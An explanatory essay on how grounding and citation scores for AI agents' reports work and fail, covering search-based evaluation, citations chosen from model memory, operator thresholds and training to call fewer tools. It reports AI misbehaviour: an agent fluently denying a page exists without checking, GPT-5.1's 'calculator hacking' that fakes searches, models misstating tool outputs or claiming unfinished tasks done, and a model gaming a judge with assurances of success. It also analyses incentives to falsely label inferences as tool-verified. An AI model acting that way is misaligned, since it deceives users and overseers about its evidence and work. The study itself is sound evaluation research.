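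Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody wrote a report on an incident. If a search would find 95% of such reports, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that no report exists to 95%. If the search would find only 40%, the ratio is about 1.7 and the probability rises to 63%. Both searches leave the same log entry, a query with zero results. Even a signed receipt proving that the search returned nothing doesn't prove that the agent looked in the right place.

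*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether an agent searched for evidence. For each question about a possible absence, an evaluator specifies in advance which records the agent should search. The final answer accounts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%, so if the question is whether anyone wrote a review of an incident, a correct "no" alone earns only 30%. Ordinary software calculates both parts from the agent's structured answer and the log of its tool calls.

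In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether a particular page had appeared in a company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the model answered that it didn't and gave a fluent account that named a meeting and a different page. It had never opened the page in question, which was among the 11 records it should have searched. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, so its combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

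Flynt then gave the question and the agent's written response to two judge models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the response 0.90 and credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity for that date. ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85.

The contrast is somewhat unfair to the judges, because Flynt gave them neither the log nor the correct answer. It does show that a judge can't verify a search from a description of it. A judge that reads the evidence, as GSAR's does, might have noticed that the agent never opened the page. Flynt's abstract also compares the judges' scores with a GroundEval score of 0.000, which is the score for the answer alone.

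Across 39 questions of this kind, the agent averaged 0.359 for its answers and 0.421 for its searches. Without any tools, the same model averaged 0.487 for its answers, which is close to guessing. The agent may have scored lower because shallow searches that found nothing made it more inclined to answer "no". But the difference is about five questions, from one model and a simulated company, so it could be chance.

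The method also depends on a good list of places to search. Flynt's software drafts the requirements by monitoring a run of the agent, and a person then reviews them. If the agent never opens a relevant database during that run, the draft will omit it, and the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

### Citations for what the model already believed

A model can write a claim from memory and then cite whichever source seems to fit. The citation wrongly suggests that the model got the claim from that source.

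Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often six small open-weight models answered from memory when the retrieved passages contained the same answer. They gave each model 800 questions with five passages per question, and selected answers containing a number or date that also appeared in the passages. They then changed that value throughout the passages, typically moving a date by 18 to 40 years, and asked again. A model that repeated the old value instead of giving the new one had answered from memory rather than from the passages.

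The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect these claims with a classifier that judges whether a passage entails a claim, but it did no better than chance. They argue that such checks can't work, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

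That explanation doesn't fit their own test. After they changed the passages, the cited text no longer agreed with the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims based on the passages did. A simple comparison of numbers would have caught all 35, so the classifier seems to have missed the contradiction.

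This argument applies better to ordinary use, where the model's memory and the source usually agree. When they agree, comparing the claim with the source can't show which of them the claim came from. This does limited harm, because a reader who follows the citation will find a passage that supports the claim, and an evaluator can reasonably call it tool-verified. Problems arise when the source changes. If a company raises a price from 40 to 50 dollars, the model may repeat the old price and cite the new price list.

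Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage can make the model cite that passage instead. In their example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

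On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. The added words gave the altered passage some apparent support, so this isn't a pure test of whether the model had used it. But a careful reader would still have preferred the passage about Ledger.

### Audits of research assistants

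AI research assistants search the web or scientific literature and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. It also cites FACT, a 2025 evaluation of whether cited pages supported the claims, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

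A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, audits 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real papers and trial records. A judge model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. Both judges had only titles and abstracts, so the body of the paper may fully support the claim in some of the partial cases.

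Sources can also be real but irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that about 40% of the valid citations from an agent called InternAgent-1.5 came from unrelated fields.

Many of these assistants consist of several agents. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent therefore relies partly on text that another model wrote. If the researcher adds a guess to its notes, the orchestrator may treat it as a finding from a source.

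In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors in three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They compared each agent's sentences with its own inputs and counted a sentence as a mistake if the inputs didn't support it, it relied on uncited material, or its citations were missing or incomplete.

| Agent's output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
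| Searcher's exact excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents were most reliable when they copied or summarised a single document. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a query together, which may explain why its summaries did much worse than those of the other two systems. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator runs on a much smaller model than the others. The figures are approximate because GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and its labels matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

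A high error rate in an agent's notes doesn't always carry through to the final report, because later agents don't use all of the notes. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of those were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes.

Hirsch and colleagues tried to fix this problem by telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and by replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the original sources. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points. Using original excerpts also helps with typed weighting, because a match with an excerpt is better evidence than a match with another agent's notes. Labeling both "tool match" would hide that difference. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues more generally that each key claim needs a link showing which evidence supports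 it and how, and that a log of an agent's actions isn't enough.

### A browser used as a calculator

Training can encourage a model to use tools for appearance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes how ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI's researchers call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers intended. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model had learned to invoke search "superficially". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as deceptive, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

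A log of such a conversation would show that the browser tool ran and returned a result, and a receipt for the call would be genuine. An evaluator would have to read the request to see that it contained a calculation instead of a search.

Williams and colleagues give rates for this and two related behaviours in later models. They used GPT-5 Thinking to label real ChatGPT replies, so the figures reflect any labelling mistakes it made.

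| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Misstating tool outputs or inventing results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |

The first two behaviours became about three times as common but remained rare. The rates cover all sampled replies, including those where the model used no tools, so they would be higher among replies that relied on a tool.

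Williams and colleagues tried to forecast these rates but missed the first increase. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's users and, before looking at data from GPT-5.4's real use, forecast a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real figure. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more honest either. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their four-word test on three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct final answers. On one set of questions, the citation moved for 14.8% of the original model's claims and for 13.6% to 18.6% of the trained agents' claims. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

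A reward based on a judge's opinion can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools would return. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to the predicted outputs, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

### When a false label earns more than an honest one

A score that gives extra credit to tool-backed claims also creates a reason to make inferences look tool-backed. Suppose a claim earns 1 if it passes as a tool match, w if it is honestly labelled as an inference, and 0 if a checker catches a false label. If the checker catches a share q of falsely labelled inferences, a false label earns 1 − q on average. Honest labelling earns more only when

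w > 1 − q

The weight of an inference must be greater than the share of false labels that the checker misses. The table applies this rule to three measured detection rates. The two from Yang and colleagues cover all kinds of unfaithful claim, so they are only a rough guide to how often a checker would catch a false label.

| Checker | Share caught | Weight above which honesty earns more |
|---|---|---|
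| GPT-6 Astra with a general question | 60% | 0.40 |
| NabaOS, for inferences presented as fact | 82% | 0.18 |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 0.13 |

GSAR's weight of 0.60 for inferences is above all three limits. An organisation that cut this weight to 0.10 because it distrusted inferences would make false labels worthwhile against every checker in the table. The limits would rise if developers trained a model on the score, because the model could learn which false labels the checker misses. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

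This rule assumes that the score is divided by the number of claims. In GSAR's own formula, a claim's type matters less than whether the judge accepts it. The table shows what would happen to the report on node X if the judge accepted claim 3, the guess about a runaway job.

| Verdict on claim 3 | GSAR | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference | 0.757 | 0.56 |
| Grounded inference | 0.919 | 0.68 |
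| Tool match | 0.927 | 0.76 |

Mislabeling the guess as a tool match instead of a grounded inference adds 0.008 to the GSAR score and 0.08 to the score with a fixed denominator. The fixed denominator penalizes replacing readings with inferences, but it also makes the gain from a false label ten times as large.

An evaluator can reduce the incentive to label falsely by subtracting a penalty p for each false label that the checker catches. Honest labelling then scores higher when w > (1 − q) − q × p. If the checker catches 60% of false labels, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold for w from 0.40 to 0.10.

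But a penalty also applies to honest claims that the checker wrongly flags, such as the one about the npm lock file. A model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out useful claims or hedging all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any such score ranks an accurate report above two others on the same work, one that overstates it and one that hedges too much.

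## What happens when each deployment sets the balance

The organisation that runs a system decides how much inference its answers may contain. Kamelhar lets each deployment set GSAR's weights, contradiction penalty, thresholds and replan limit in a configuration file that the software loads at startup. An operator can make answers rely less on checks and more on inference by changing the weights, lowering the pass mark, choosing a more lenient judge or having the agent call fewer tools.

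### Settings that operators already have

Several commercial products have a pass mark or a switch of this kind. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with up to 200 passages and returns a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. A separate citation threshold, also from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.6, controls how strong the support must be before the service cites a passage for a claim. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations.

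The service treats each sentence as one claim. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then says in a second sentence that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation because half of it is wrong, and the answer scores 0.54. An application that accepted scores above 0.5 would show this answer, while one that required 0.6 would withhold it.

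Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar filter. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* gives the example of blocking answers that score below 0.6. It suggests a higher threshold for financial services and warns that this will block more answers. Operators also choose what happens to an answer that fails, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*.

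Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building company chatbots, has a switch called "Use general knowledge". Microsoft advises operators to turn it off if they want answers based only on their own sources. With the switch on, according to a Microsoft support note, the chatbot uses both the company's sources and the model's general knowledge, and falls back on the model when the sources contain no answer. An employee could therefore get one answer from the staff handbook and the next from the model's memory. Turning the switch off may not fully prevent this, since Microsoft describes in another support note a customer whose chatbot still seemed to mix the model's knowledge into its answers afterwards.

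### Setting the weight of inference to zero

Kamelhar suggests that deployments with strict regulatory requirements push the weights of inference and domain knowledge towards 0, so that no action follows without evidence from a tool. In GSAR's formula, this advice has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose a report contains one tool match and nine inferences that nothing supports. With a weight of 0, the inferences disappear from both the numerator and the denominator:

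S = 1.00 / (1.00 + 9 × 0) = 1

The table compares this result with other weights and with the fixed-denominator score, which divides by the plain number of claims.

| Weight of inference | GSAR | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (default) | 0.156 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.526 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.847 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.10 |

At the default weight, GSAR would start a new investigation. At any weight below about 0.028, the report would pass. At 0, it would get a perfect score of 1 even if the evidence contradicted all nine inferences. The report on node X would also score 1, up from 0.757, and would go out with its guess about a runaway job and its false statement that the saturation was transient.

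A weight of 0 blocks reports that contain only inference, because GSAR gives them its neutral score of 0.5 and the system replans. But adding one accurate reading, even an irrelevant one, raises the score to 1.

The fixed denominator gives 0.1 because the nine inferences still count as claims. With a weight of 0, the score would be 0.1 even if all nine were sound deductions. To score 0.80, at least four out of five claims would need direct support from a tool or source. That seems to be the aim of a strict deployment, but it leaves little room for the inferences a diagnosis requires.

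One compromise gives unsupported inferences full weight in the denominator and leaves supported ones out of the calculation. The report above would still score 0.1, while a report with one tool match and nine sound deductions would score 1. This version doesn't penalise good reasoning, but it depends heavily on which inferences the judge considers supported.

### Changing the pass mark or the judge

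Lowering the pass mark has much the same effect as lowering the weight of inference in GSAR. The table shows how many unsupported inferences a report with eight tool matches can contain and still pass. The 0.70 and 0.95 marks come from the lenient and strict profiles in Oracle's code example.

| Weight of inference | Pass mark 0.70 | Pass mark 0.80 | Pass mark 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
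| 0.30 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

An operator that advertises a strict pass mark of 0.95 could still accept more unsupported inferences than the default settings allow if it sets the weight to 0.10. Outsiders therefore need to know both the pass mark and the weight.

The choice of judge can matter even more. GPT-5.4 passed 135 of 200 flawed summaries, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 24. Kamelhar recommends Opus for deployments that put safety first and GPT-5.4 for those that need high throughput. Changing judges will probably require adjusting the pass mark too. The balance can also shift without the operator choosing to change it, because a provider may update the judge model, so Kamelhar recommends periodically recalibrating the weights and thresholds against the same set of human-graded reports.

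### Calling fewer tools

An operator can also leave the score unchanged and collect less evidence. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this idea for fact-checking. For each atomic claim, a model either gives a verdict or writes a search query. It starts with no evidence, so if it is confident enough then, it answers from trained knowledge alone. Otherwise it searches, adds the results to its evidence and chooses again, up to a fixed number of searches.

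Xie and colleagues report that FIRE performed slightly better than several competing systems while cutting model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average. The table compares FIRE with SAFE, which always makes a fixed number of searches, on the same 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini.

| | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE with search disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $0.43 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
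| Search cost | $2.93 | $0.20 | – |
| False claims caught, FacTool-QA | 79% | 59% | 48% |
| False claims caught, FELM-WK | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| False claims caught, BingCheck | 69% | 67% | 57% |

On two of the three datasets, FIRE saved most of the money with almost no loss in performance. On FacTool-QA, which Xie and colleagues think contains rarer facts, it caught about 33 of 56 false claims, compared with 44 for SAFE. It also accepted more of the true claims, so both systems were right about 81% of the time. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that FIRE missed many more false claims. With the stronger GPT-4o, the gap was smaller, with FIRE catching 71% of false claims and SAFE 77%. Today's models would probably do better from memory.

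Skipping a search does less harm if the search would have found poor evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that passages from a basic search engine made language models less accurate on climate claims from social media. Across the models tested, replacing retrieved passages with evidence chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

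#### Telling models to use tools sparingly

The simplest way to reduce tool calls is to tell the model to make fewer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks ranging from easy arithmetic to questions about fictional entities, which no model could answer from memory. When told that tools were expensive, Qwen3-4B skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For each call saved per task, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost no accuracy under the same instruction, so the effect on accuracy depends on the model.

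Models' internal activations appear to contain better information about when a tool is needed than the models' behaviour suggests. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Based on the prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

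#### Training models to call fewer tools

Some reduction is reasonable because ordinary training can encourage too many calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when developers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, its tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 turns. The usual remedy is to add a reward for making fewer calls, and results have varied:

- *ToolSciVer* (2026), which checks scientific claims against figures and tables, lowered calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on two tests.
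- *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the reward to the difficulty of each problem. On a mathematics competition, it made 44% fewer calls and gained 6.6 points of accuracy. An earlier method called OTC lost accuracy in the same study, by 14.2% in one case.
- *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model can earn such rewards by dropping calls whether or not it needs them. Its own method made 18% fewer calls and raised average accuracy by 1.85 points.
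- *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, turned the number of calls into an operator setting. After one training run, the operator puts a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt. Before training, a judge model estimates how many calls each task needs and lists the evidence required. The cost of an attempt is then

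u = calls / estimated calls needed + share of required evidence not found

with repeated calls counted twice. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the bonus or penalty below 0.5, and γ is larger for low effort, which makes each extra call more expensive. If a model answers correctly from memory, it has made no calls and found no evidence, so u is 1 and the reward is 1. A model that finds all the evidence with half the estimated calls has a u of 0.5 and earns more. The reward therefore favours efficient checking over no checking. By contrast, *Beacon* (2026), a method for questions about images, gives its highest reward to correct answers without tools whenever the model can solve the problem that way.

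Ye and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools.

| Model | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% correct, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2% correct, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3% correct, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The 9B model made 59% fewer calls at low effort with almost the same success rate. A judge model classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as adding no information, but 21% as necessary.

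The losses were clearer on four other question sets, where most questions needed only two facts and there was less waste to remove. On 2Wiki, one of these sets, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. Ye and colleagues' version of OTC had larger problems. It halved the 4B model's calls on 2Wiki, and accuracy fell from 66% to 52%. During training of the 27B model, it reduced tool use to 0.01 calls per attempt.

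Accuracy doesn't measure everything that is lost when a model skips a tool call. If the model gives the right date without searching, its accuracy is unchanged, but the reader has no source to check.

### The case for local choice

Kamelhar argues that the same claim may deserve different weights in different organisations, because they treat different sources as authoritative. A weather service might give its own sensors full weight and a public website much less. Weights learned from everyone's reports might suit one organisation but mislead another, so Kamelhar calls local calibration "the more honest choice". The large differences between tools support this argument.

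Checks also cost money and time. Xie and colleagues estimated that verifying one atomic claim cost about $0.02 in 2024. Fadeeva and colleagues found that one small model averaged 23 claims per answer, which would cost about $0.46 to verify at that rate. Prices have fallen since, but agents also make more calls. Ye and colleagues point out that each result stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again on every later turn. In 221 GAIA runs, their judge model classified 68% of calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence. Removing only those calls would save money without losing any verification.

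Some readers also want inference. An engineer who asks why node X slowed down already has the CPU graph and needs a likely cause. A regulator reading a filing may want only traceable figures, so a single balance between verified and inferred evidence would serve one of these readers badly.

### The case against local choice

Scores from deployments with different settings aren't comparable. The report on node X scores 0.757 with GSAR's defaults, 0.862 if inference has a weight of 0.30, and 1 if inference has a weight of 0. Three organisations could publish these as grounding scores for the same text, and a customer using them to choose between products would mostly be comparing settings.

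Operators also have a financial reason to prefer the cheaper evidence. They pay for each search immediately, but the cost of a false claim may come months later and fall on someone else. A replan costs far more than a rewrite, so operators can save money by lowering the threshold for replanning, which makes replans rarer. This argument is based on incentives, and the direct evidence for it comes from models that dropped necessary calls under a reward. But a bank that expects to pay for its own mistakes may well choose stricter settings than any common standard would require.

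Readers usually can't see this trade-off. A company could halve the number of searches behind its reports without changing their format or tone. The Copilot Studio case suggests that even an operator may not know whether a setting has worked.

These objections apply mainly to undisclosed settings. They are weaker when a hospital and a newspaper use different weights but both publish enough for others to compare their reports.

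### If the score becomes a training reward

Kamelhar proposes several ways to use GSAR beyond checking finished reports. Developers could train a model to prefer reports with high scores, or reward it claim by claim, which would steer it towards tool matches. They could also leave the model unchanged, have it write several drafts and keep those that pass.

In the first case, the local settings shape what the model learns. With a weight of 0 for inference, a report with one tool match gets the maximum reward however many unsupported inferences it also contains. This reward would not discourage those inferences, and if users liked confident explanations, another part of the training might encourage more of them. Restoring the weight to 0.60 later would change the score but not what the model had already learned.

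Rewarding individual claims would cause a different problem. If a claim that matches a tool result earns 1.00 and a sound inference earns 0.60, the model gets more reward for reporting another tool reading than for giving an explanation. It might also make tool calls for the sake of appearance, as GPT-5.1 did when it used its browser as a calculator.

Choosing among drafts carries less risk because the model doesn't learn from the score, but it still favours drafts whose faults the judge misses. Suppose a judge passes 10% of faulty drafts and a model writes eight faulty drafts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Kamelhar recommends using different models as writer and judge, which may reduce shared errors but doesn't remove this bias.

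Developers who do train on such a score should keep the standard fixed while the model changes. Ye and colleagues did this by estimating the number of calls needed before training began. OTC instead compares each attempt with the shortest correct one the model has recently produced, so its standard tightens as the model makes fewer calls. A grounding reward would need a fixed judge and fixed weights. People would also need to grade new reports to detect when the model has learned to exploit the judge or the weights.

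### Remedies

#### Reporting two numbers

An operator can report two figures that don't depend on a weight: the verified share, which is the percentage of claims that match a tool or source, and the percentage of inferences that have adequate support. The table compares them with a GSAR score that gives inference a weight of 0.

| Report | GSAR, inference at 0 | Verified share | Supported inferences |
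|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tool matches | 1.00 | 100% | None to assess |
| One tool match, nine sound deductions | 1.00 | 10% | 9 of 9 |
| One tool match, nine unsupported inferences | 1.00 | 10% | 0 of 9 |
| Node X | 1.00 | 40% | 0 of 3 |

This remedy takes the least extra work because GSAR's judge already produces the labels. Kamelhar recommends saving every claim's class and the judge's explanation with the report, so that others can recalculate the result without repeating the investigation. Readers could also detect some reductions in tool use from the verified share, since claims without a tool result or source can't count as verified.

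The two numbers still depend on the judge. A writer can raise the verified share by adding irrelevant readings, and a lenient judge can inflate the share of supported inferences. Human reviewers should therefore grade a sample of the inferences.

#### Requiring verification before an action

An operator can require a minimum share of the claims behind each action to be verified before software may take it. Averages are a poor basis for deciding whether software may restart a server or make an insurance payment. For a payment, the minimum might be 100%, so the policy number, amount and date would all have to be verified.

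*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the software company FlowX.AI. Ordinary software looks for each extracted value in the original document by exact match, by near match, or beside a label such as "Total:". It also checks that the line items add up to the total. If the software can't confirm the key values, the system sends the document to a person. The paper's insurance example uses invented figures, so it illustrates the design but doesn't test it.

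This approach works best for values that appear in a document. For node X, software could verify that a background job was running and using most of the CPU, but the claim that the job caused the slowdown would still be an inference. A rule that required 100% of claims to be verified, including the cause, would block almost every automatic repair. A better rule would require software to verify all the factual premises and, if the action is hard to reverse, a person to approve the conclusion.

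A strict rule also increases the incentive to apply a false "tool match" label, because the label now permits an action. Software should therefore check the label against the recorded tool output.

#### Publishing a reference score

Operators could keep their own settings and also publish a reference score, calculated with a common formula, common weights and a named judge. If the report on node X had a local score of 1 but a reference score of 0.56 (using the fixed denominator and GSAR's default weights), readers could see that the local settings were lenient.

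Recalculating the weights takes almost no work when the operator has saved the labels. Using a common judge takes an extra model call for each report, although a random sample of reports would be enough to compare deployments. The reference would need maintenance because providers update and withdraw models. The reference can't show whether an operator's tools are suitable, since a claim that matches a faulty sensor still gets full credit under the reference settings.

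#### Calibrating on human-graded reports

Kamelhar recommends having humans grade a sample of 100 to 200 reports. At 15 minutes per report, grading 200 would take 50 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work for a system that handles serious incidents.

If an operator finds from the grades that inferences are often wrong and lowers their weight to match, GSAR gives higher scores to reports that mix unsupported inferences with tool matches. Lowering the weight makes sense with a fixed denominator, because then it can't raise the score.

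With GSAR's own formula, it is safer to keep the weights and use the grades to choose the pass mark. A pass mark can separate good reports from bad ones only if better reports tend to score higher. In Kamelhar's test with flawed summaries they did not, so an operator should check this first. The grades also apply only to the system that produced the reports, so the operator needs to grade a new sample after changing the judge, the tools or the limit on tool calls.
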